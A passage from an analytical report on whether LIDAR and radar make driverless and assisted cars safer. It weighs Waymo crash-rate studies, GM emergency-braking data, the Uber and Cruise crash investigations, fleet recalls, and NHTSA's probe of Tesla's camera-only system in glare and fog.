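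The network in *LEAD* had a similar fault at first. When its next route point was in the adjacent lane, it steered towards the point and ignored other traffic, even in clear weather on open roads.

End-to-end planners also make open-loop tests harder to interpret. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) measured how often its camera-based planner chose a path that would have led to a collision in the nuScenes recordings. The rate was 0.09% with all cameras, 0.22% with only the front camera, and 1.83% with blank images. It stayed low even with blank images because in most recorded moments there is nothing to hit. In closed-loop simulation with working cameras, the same design succeeded on only 23% of routes. A low collision rate on recorded drives is therefore poor evidence that a planner can do without a sensor.

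## What crash statistics from deployed cars show

Waymo's driverless cars have driven far enough for researchers to measure their crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers, using police records and insurance claims. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate. Working out how much of the difference comes from the sensors is much harder.

### Turning crash reports into a crash rate

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of impact. Until June 2025 the rule covered almost any contact, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report a much smaller share of their crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they don't tell the police about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with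 injuries.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, dealt with this by having people read the reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint published in July, started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers removed 239 that weren't crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, and two more whose written accounts were too incomplete to judge.

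For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79, which together make up 22%. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of these crashes, 64 of them without a human driver. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company in the data publishes its driverless mileage.

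Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that period. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%).

The result varies by city. The intervals in this table follow from the crash counts if the human rate is treated as exact.

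| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

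The Austin figure rests on two crashes and says almost nothing about how safe the cars are there.

The reasonable-person standard has a large effect on the result. If Teoh and colleagues had left out the "maybe" cases, 25 crashes would have remained and Waymo's rate would have been 88% lower than the human rate. If they had counted all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in their sample, it would have been about 1.8 times the human rate. They argue that their choice was cautious, because the reports mention police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" cases and 42% of the "maybe" cases. But the reports also mention it in 16% of the much larger "no" group, which brings the total to about 180 incidents, slightly more than the 159 they counted. The standard therefore looks about right rather than cautious. Police may also be more likely to come when a car has no driver.

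### Rear-end crashes as a rough measure of detection

Of the IIHS figures, the rate at which Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead comes closest to measuring detection. A car that does this has usually detected the other vehicle too late, misjudged its speed or followed too closely. Waymo's cars had two such two-vehicle crashes in 50 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 22 over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 91% lower, with an interval of 63% to 98%.

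This is good evidence that Waymo's cars rarely fail to stop for traffic, but it is weak evidence about fusion. The back of a car is a large target for both a camera and a LIDAR, and many drivers who rear-end another car were looking at something else. A camera-only system that monitors the road continuously might avoid most of the same crashes.

Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% lower than for human drivers, with an interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. This rate is relevant to Musk's argument that disagreement between sensors adds risk. If fusion made Waymo's cars brake often for phantom objects, drivers behind should hit them more than usual, but there is no sign of that.

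Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, checked the rear-end result without using mileage, which allowed the inclusion of every company that files reports. The method, *quasi-induced exposure*, assumes that how often other drivers run into a type of car reflects how much that car is on the road. It divides the number of times the car hits the vehicle ahead by the number of times it is hit from behind. For human drivers the ratio is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23, and without Waymo it was 0.14, with a much wider interval of 0 to 0.45. Teoh and colleagues counted 2 crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and 13 in which one was hit from behind, a ratio of 0.15.

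Jang also found that a language model reading the companies' written accounts agreed with the recorded damage in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. Jang attributes this to the wording, since the operators write the accounts themselves, and therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the recorded damage. Teoh and colleagues judged who hit whom from the same written accounts, so they may have missed some crashes of this kind, but the close match between Jang's ratio and the IIHS counts suggests that any such error is small.

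Pedestrians and cyclists are harder to detect than the back of a car, but Waymo's cars had too few crashes with them in 50 million miles for a reliable comparison with human drivers. They had one police-reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist crash rate was 19% higher than the human rate, with an uncertainty interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

### Waymo's own figures and the insurance claims

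Waymo has published comparisons over much longer distances. The latest peer-reviewed paper by its researchers, Kusano et al. (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026, again excluding freeways. The intervals below are again based on the crash counts alone.

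| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower | 77% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower | 92% to 98% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower | 85% to 99% |

The last row reflects about 3 crashes, against 58 expected. With so many miles driven, the choice of human benchmark adds more uncertainty to the injury figures than chance does.

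Waymo adjusts its human benchmark in two ways. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher on dense streets.

The combined effect is greatest in San Francisco. Waymo's human benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, because theirs covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer for a service that works mainly in the dense centre, but the percentage difference between its cars and human drivers depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

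The choice of human benchmark also explains much of the difference in the cyclist results. Waymo reports 9 injury crashes with cyclists, against 65 expected, a reduction of 86%. The IIHS study uses a lower human rate, and Waymo's rate would be only about a third below it. For pedestrians, Waymo reports 7 injury crashes against 93 expected, a difference too large for the benchmark alone to explain.

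Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which often have automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This suggests that Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones. These are liability claims, so they over-represent crashes that the insured car caused.

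None of these studies is fully independent. Waymo took part in the insurance study, and even the IIHS researchers had to rely on the company's own mileage figures.

### What the data can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among the driverless cars they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

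At human drivers' rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. To be clearly better than human drivers, Waymo's cars would have to be in no more than one, regardless of fault. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to test fatal crashes separately, and includes them in its category for serious injuries. Its total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths.

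Waymo also cites a simulation in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is some reason to expect fewer deaths, but many fatal crashes start with a driver speeding or running a red light, and software can avoid those just by obeying the law.

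### Why a low crash rate doesn't isolate fusion

Every comparison so far is between a whole driving system and a whole population of drivers, so none isolates the effect of LIDAR and radar. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 32. An alert, law-abiding system with only cameras might have had 35, in which case LIDAR and radar prevent 3 crashes, or it might have had 70, in which case they prevent 38. Waymo's crash rate would be the same either way, and the company has no driverless camera-only fleet to compare with.

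Unlike Waymo's software, human drivers are sometimes drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo's researchers have modelled an unimpaired driver who is watching the road, but they can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

The types of crash Waymo avoids suggest that driving behaviour matters a great deal. Its cars had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, against 72 expected. Many such crashes happen because a driver is going too fast or falls asleep, so avoiding them depends little on detecting other road users. The sensors are more likely to have contributed to the pedestrian result, though lower speeds and constant attention also did.

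The cars also operate under favourable conditions. They use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Remote staff can give the software extra information in confusing situations. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, also combined cameras, LIDAR and radar, but took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023, so having all three sensors doesn't guarantee a safe system.

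Empty cars account for some of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Across all the driverless cars in Jang's data, empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent gap in injury severity between their crashes and human drivers' crashes. Having nobody inside affects only how often a crash injures someone, so it can't explain why the cars crash less often or deploy fewer airbags.

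Comparisons within Waymo's fleet could reveal more about the sensors. For instance, if LIDAR makes up for what cameras miss in the dark, Waymo's advantage over human drivers might be larger at night. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark, but without mileage by time of day, those shares can't be converted into crash rates. Waymo could also compare its successive sensor designs, but its published figures combine them, and every design includes LIDAR.

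### Comparisons with Tesla

Comparing Waymo's robotaxis with Tesla's, which use only cameras, seems the obvious test, but the IIHS study's data end in 2024, before Tesla's taxis started carrying passengers. Later data have a more basic gap in mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* points out that researchers can't compare crash rates between companies or technologies without mileage, and that other companies don't share it the way Waymo does.

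Su Yang reported that Tesla's driverless taxis had driven 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September 2026. Over that distance, the human rate in the IIHS study would produce 8 police-reportable crashes, and Waymo's rate would produce 2 or 3. If Tesla's taxis had 5, their true rate could plausibly match either. Telling the two apart would require data from far more miles, broken down by city and month.

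Researchers would also have to decide which of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to count. Companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description that Teoh and colleagues read, and all of some. Researchers can't apply the reasonable-person standard to a crash without a description. They could still count airbag deployments and serious injuries, because companies report these in separate fields, but these events are rarer, so estimating their rates takes more miles of driving.

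Tesla started its service with employees in the cars as safety monitors. Monitors can prevent crashes that the software would have had, so the crash rate with them on board reflects both the software and the person. The two companies' service areas, hours and speeds also differ, so even perfectly measured crash rates would not isolate the effect of the sensors.

Tesla's supervised system is even harder to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the crash reports for Level 2 systems to the size of its fleet rather than to a higher risk per mile. A supervised car's crash rate also depends on the driver, who can correct the software but, as IIHS notes, may stop paying attention or trust it too much. Drivers also choose where to use the system, and probably use it more on easy roads. The crash rate could therefore be low or high because of the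 drivers and roads, regardless of how well the cameras detect objects.

### Emergency braking with and without radar

A better comparison would change little besides the sensors. Automatic emergency braking comes closest, because one manufacturer has sold it with different sensors. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020*, matched 10.9 million General Motors vehicles to police reports from 14 states. Some had camera-based braking, while others used either radar or a fusion of sensors, and the researchers treated these others as one group. Like Jang, they compared how often each type ran into the vehicle ahead with how often other drivers hit it from behind.

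| Equipment | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | Ratio | Reduction after adjustment | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,949 | 57,713 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Camera, warning only | 9,408 | 18,635 | 0.50 | 20% | 25% |
| Camera, automatic braking | 4,981 | 14,122 | 0.35 | 40% | 55% |
| Radar or fusion, automatic braking | 2,074 | 6,205 | 0.33 | 45% | 58% |

After adjustment for 13 other factors, including driver age, weather, speed limit and vehicle type, vehicles with radar or fusion had about 8% fewer of these crashes than vehicles with camera braking (0.55 / 0.60 = 0.92). Chance variation in the raw counts alone could shift that ratio by about 6% either way. The gap for injury crashes is smaller and is based on about a ninth as many crashes, so it could easily be due to chance.

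Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2017-2021*, found a wider gap. Systems with radar or fusion reduced crashes by 49% and camera systems by 40%, so cars with radar or fusion had about 15% fewer crashes than cars with camera systems. The reductions in injury crashes were 57% and 53%. The two reports cover several of the same model years, so the second is only partly independent of the first.

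The method seems sound. It would overstate the benefit if automatic emergency braking made other drivers more likely to hit the car from behind. But MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organisation, checked this against real mileage and found that cars with the feature were hit from behind no more often than cars without it, and in some cases less often.

The sensors' role in causing the gap is less certain. The camera system worked only below 50 miles per hour, although its effect didn't differ significantly with the speed limit. It reduced crashes by about 47% in sedans, close to the figure for radar or fusion, but by less in larger vehicles. The gap may therefore come partly from how General Motors fitted the camera system to different vehicles. General Motors also paid for the research and employed three of the 2022 report's five authors.

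A MITRE study of several manufacturers found that emergency braking reduced crashes most in the newest cars, from model years 2021 to 2023. UMTRI (2026), the University of Michigan institute that ran the General Motors studies, reports that cars with emergency braking from model years 2020 to 2024 had 57% fewer rear-end injury crashes, and that cars with pedestrian braking had 35% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians in front of the car. It doesn't break these figures down by sensor type.

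These results suggest that adding radar to a car with a camera modestly reduces one type of crash. They provide little evidence about how much a second sensor matters in a driverless car, where no human driver can compensate when the sensors miss a vehicle.

None of these crash studies compares the same model with and without LIDAR. Tesla made a similar comparison possible for radar in 2021, when it stopped installing radar but kept building the same models. Researchers could use police reports to compare how often cars built before and after the change ran into the vehicle ahead. But Tesla also turned off the radar in cars that already had it, so the two groups had different working sensors only for a limited time, and the company was changing the software during that time.

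## What crash investigations and recalls show

Investigators of a single crash can often tell which part of the car failed, because its recordings let them trace its response to a road user step by step, from the first sensor reading to the brakes. They can then ask whether another type of sensor would have changed the outcome. Crash statistics compare whole cars, so they can't show which part failed.

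### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Uber had built the car by adding a LIDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras to a Volvo SUV. The car's software fused data from all three types of sensor, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The distances in this table were calculated from the recorded speeds.

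| Time before impact | Distance | How the software classed her | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object (from LIDAR) | Stay still |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Drive along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72–52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
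| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Ride along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | Move into the car's path |

Radar and LIDAR detected the woman more than 3 seconds before she became visible in the video from the forward cameras. She appears in the video only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was 38 metres away. A neural network might have found her in the images sooner than a person watching the video could, but a camera-only car would probably have detected her much later than this one did.

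The software failed at tracking and prediction. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking steadily across the road, and predicted her path from a default for the new class. It expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and unknown objects to stay put. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

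The car had enough room to stop even after several of these resets. At about 72 km/h, it needed about 40 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed. If the software had predicted her path when it first classed her as a bicycle, 50 metres away, the car could have stopped short of her.

The fusion step lost information too. Radar detected her first and estimated her speed. When LIDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history or known speed. Uber's merging rule favoured some sensors over others and recent observations over old ones, so a new detection could replace an earlier one instead of adding to it, which reduces the benefit of a second sensor. The lost speed estimate may not have mattered much here, because radar mainly measures movement towards or away from the car, and she was walking across its path.

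### Why Uber's car didn't brake

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but was programmed to hold off braking for a second, which Uber called *action suppression*. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, though the car didn't alert her that the pause had begun. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

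Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the crash, its test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking. But Uber reduced the risk from false alarms in a way that made the outcome much worse when the hazard was real.

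After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Police found that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. If full braking had begun 0.2 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 23 km/h instead of 63, and she would have had slightly longer to get out of its way.

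The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which used a radar and a camera, might have prevented the crash, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car was driving itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic for a dark road, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, the simulation suggests that a much simpler set of sensors, connected directly to the brakes, could have outperformed Uber's.

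The employee, who was the last safeguard, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or at least reduce the impact.

Another type of sensor would have done little for Uber's car. The company's later changes show that it thought the problem lay in how the car tracked objects and braked. The software now keeps an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and it brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when it can't avoid a collision. Volvo's emergency braking now stays on as well.

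### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the crash and released the analysis in a filing with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent found no evidence of a faulty sensor or computer.

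The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both of them, and had predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But its path planning didn't account for that possible collision or for where the pedestrian might end up.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had commanded its brakes at least 0.78 seconds before reaching her, about when she landed in its lane. It began braking only 0.25 seconds before. By then its tracking of her had become intermittent, and the software detected only that something occupied the space ahead. The car slowed from 31 to 30 km/h before it hit her.

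Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, which leaves about 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and the last moment to brake. Many human drivers would need more time at night, since they typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to something unexpected, but 2.1 seconds is a long time for a computer already tracking both her and the Nissan. Software that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would probably have stopped in time.

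The dragging had a different cause. After an impact, Cruise's software used the positions of nearby objects, tracked by LIDAR, to work out which part of the car had been hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that the LIDARs detected only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a side collision. That triggered a manoeuvre to the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that would have followed a frontal collision.

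The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrongly labelled, so the software moved the car to find a better place to stop, reaching 12 km/h. The woman's body was holding back the left rear wheel, and the car finally stopped when a wheel-speed sensor detected too large a mismatch with the other wheels.

A camera on the left side had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never tracked them. The camera could have corrected the LIDAR's error, but the Cruise software that located the impact didn't use it. A car that fuses its sensors to detect traffic may not fuse them for every other task.

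A contact sensor under the car might have helped, but so would a more cautious rule about driving on after a collision. Exponent notes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking. Software could follow the same rule without knowing where the impact was.

### Recalls of driverless fleets

In the United States, a company must file a recall even if it corrects a safety defect with a software update, so recalls reveal faults that have caused little harm. Most of Waymo's recalls concern objects that its cars had probably detected.

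Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars hit the same pickup truck minutes apart in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, partly across another lane. Waymo said that its software had mispredicted the pickup's motion because the pickup wasn't facing the way it was moving. The software had drawn an accurate box around the pickup, with the right heading, and this led to the wrong prediction.

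In May 2024, an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at about 13 km/h. The pole stood at road level, without a kerb. According to Waymo, the software had given the pole too low a damage score, and the map didn't mark the hard edge of the road. Waymo corrected both and recalled all 672 of its driverless cars. This was a failure of planning rather than detection, since LIDAR detects poles easily.

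A recall of 1,212 cars in May 2025 is harder to classify. It covered collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo counted 16 of these between 2022 and late 2024, none causing injuries. The software may have failed to detect the barriers or misjudged what they were. A LIDAR scan may return only a handful of points from a chain a few centimetres thick, and the chain fills only a thin line of pixels in a camera image. If detection did fail, this would be an example of fusion failing because thin objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

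In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. LIDAR can measure the shape of a bus and perhaps its extended stop arm, but only a camera can detect the flashing lights. In one case in Atlanta, Waymo said that its car had approached from an angle where neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible. A human driver might still have guessed from the stopped bus that children were about to cross, so the car probably failed to infer this from the scene. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported in November that the regulator was examining whether the recall had worked.

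Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also fuses several types of sensor. It recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after a collision in Las Vegas, because its software could wrongly predict how another car would move.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The main official investigation of camera-only driving concerns Tesla's supervised system, FSD. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in which glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it had counted nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million cars, up from 2.4 million.

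The alleged defect is a failure of the monitor Tesla added when it began removing radar in mid-2021, not the lack of radar or LIDAR. The monitor should recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor either failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records include further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

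The cameras missed an object, and the monitor that should have caught such failures did not. A monitor that relies on camera images has to detect problems from the same degraded data. Reliability-weighted fusion networks share this weakness.

The driver was supposed to be the backup, but the driver's eyes and the car's cameras both depend on visible light. Low sun or fog that hides a vehicle from the cameras can also hide it from the driver, when the driver most needs a warning. Glare can make both fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure in redundant systems. Radar doesn't use visible light, so it wouldn't have this weakness.

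Tesla began work on an improved camera monitor on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the improved version might have affected three of the nine crashes and would have made no difference in the other six. NHTSA is also examining six more recent, possibly related incidents, and it believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to crashes going unreported.

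Radar would plausibly have helped in many of these crashes, because the back of a vehicle is one of the easiest things for it to detect, even in fog and dust. LIDAR would have helped mainly in glare. Radar's benefit is least certain in the fatal crash, because a pedestrian reflects radar far more weakly than a car does. Many older car radars also ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for signs and bridges, so a simple radar might not have made the car brake for a stopped vehicle. NHTSA hasn't published any test of what radar would have changed.

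### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

Tesla has apparently considered the question itself. One document it gave NHTSA was titled "Radar Saves Us". In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, the agency described the document as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras. The agency asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind the document, and for an explanation of how it related to changes in the monitor's design.

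The document's title is suggestive, but its contents aren't public. They could describe tests in which radar prevented crashes, the argument of a team that lost an internal debate, or something more limited. The title is a reason to seek the test records, but it is weak evidence until someone publishes them.

The rest of the letter contains 23 other requests, some of which could produce better evidence about sensors than the crashes. The agency asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for comparisons of performance before and after the switch to cameras alone, and for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let it calculate crash rates. Another request concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which seems likely to make drivers slower to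 notice it.

Tesla's main public answer to the glare problem is "direct photon counting", which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation. The term seems to mean feeding the network raw readings from the camera sensor. Ordinary cameras can lose detail in very bright areas when they convert those readings into an image suited to human eyes. Raw readings keep that detail unless the sensor itself has saturated, so the approach could well reduce the effect of glare.

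Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera lens. Raw camera readings might preserve a faint contrast that ordinary processing would erase, but they can't restore light that didn't reach the lens.

Outsiders can't check how well photon counting works. Tesla presented the method to NHTSA in July 2025 and asked the agency to keep the presentation secret, arguing in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that disclosure would cause "substantial competitive harm". NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a related reply was entirely confidential, so no public version exists. Tesla had made a similar request for its first response in the case, adding in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear its brand. Some of this information may have real commercial value,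 but the public has only a claim made to investors, without data.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. The company asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. NHTSA extended the deadline for those eight to September 23, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation is an engineering analysis, the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026).

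### Braking for nothing

Another federal inquiry concerned possible false alarms by Tesla's cars, rather than misses like those in the low-visibility crashes. It began in February 2022, after 354 owners had complained that their cars braked suddenly for no obvious reason while a driver-assistance feature was on. The inquiry covered about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, and the agency closed it in July 2026.

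The complaints came soon after Tesla had started removing radar, but they aren't enough to show whether its removal increased needless braking or, as Musk's account of sensor contention implies, reduced it. Owners report such events voluntarily, press coverage encourages more reports, and nobody has published the number of needless brakings per kilometre for the same models with and without radar.

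A false alarm that stops a car on a fast road can cause serious harm. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in the United States involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from its reports. The cars could have stopped because the system detected a phantom object, because a monitor had flagged the camera data as unreliable, because the driver hadn't responded to warnings, or for some unrelated reason. Only the first two explanations would involve the sensors.

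In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every update since April 2023 meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and to describe any effect on missed detections. Uber faced the same trade-off between false alarms and missed detections in 2018 and chose a one-second pause before braking. If Tesla's answers become public, they could show whether it made the monitor less sensitive to avoid annoying drivers.

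### The cases by failing step

| Case | Sensors | Step that failed | Would another type of sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Tracking, prediction and the rule for emergency braking | Unlikely, as the car detected her at 108 m |
| Cruise, first impact, 2023 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Prediction and planning | Unlikely, as the car was tracking both parties |
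| Cruise, dragging, 2023 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Locating the impact, the map and the rule for moving afterwards | Perhaps a contact sensor, but a camera already showed her legs |
| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Prediction | Unlikely |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Planning and the map | Unlikely |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Unclear, possibly detection | Unclear |
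| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Understanding the scene or applying the rule | Unlikely, as only cameras can read the lights |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | Cameras, LIDAR, radar | Prediction | Unlikely |
| Tesla, low visibility, 2023 onwards | Cameras | Sensing, detection and the monitor | Probably radar, in many of the crashes |
| Tesla, unexpected braking, from 2021 | Cameras, and radar in some cars | Unclear | Unclear |
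| Tesla, stationary in traffic, 2026 reports | Cameras | Unknown, because of redactions | Unknown |

The choice of cases partly explains the pattern in the table, where cars with several types of sensor seem to fail because of their software and camera-only cars because of poor visibility. NHTSA opened the low-visibility investigation to examine crashes in glare, fog and dust, so every crash in it involves poor visibility. Tesla's cars also have planning failures, and a table built from investigations of those would look different.

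The pattern is still what one would expect if LIDAR and radar prevent many crashes. Suppose a camera-only fleet would have 100 crashes from missed objects and 20 from bad prediction or planning, and adding LIDAR would prevent 90 of the crashes from missed objects. Investigators would then find 10 crashes from missed objects and 20 from prediction or planning. LIDAR would have prevented three-quarters of all the crashes, but the reports could make sensors seem like a minor issue. The reports would look the same if the camera-only fleet would have had only 10 crashes from missed objects and LIDAR had prevented none.

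### What case reports leave out

A case report describes a failure in detail without showing how common it is. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Without knowing how many people crossed in front of them away from a crosswalk, nobody can tell whether the software failed in one such encounter in a thousand or in nearly all of them. Likewise, nobody can work out a crash rate from the nine Tesla crashes without knowing how far FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust. Monthly mileage alone wouldn't be enough, because only a small part of it comes from such driving.

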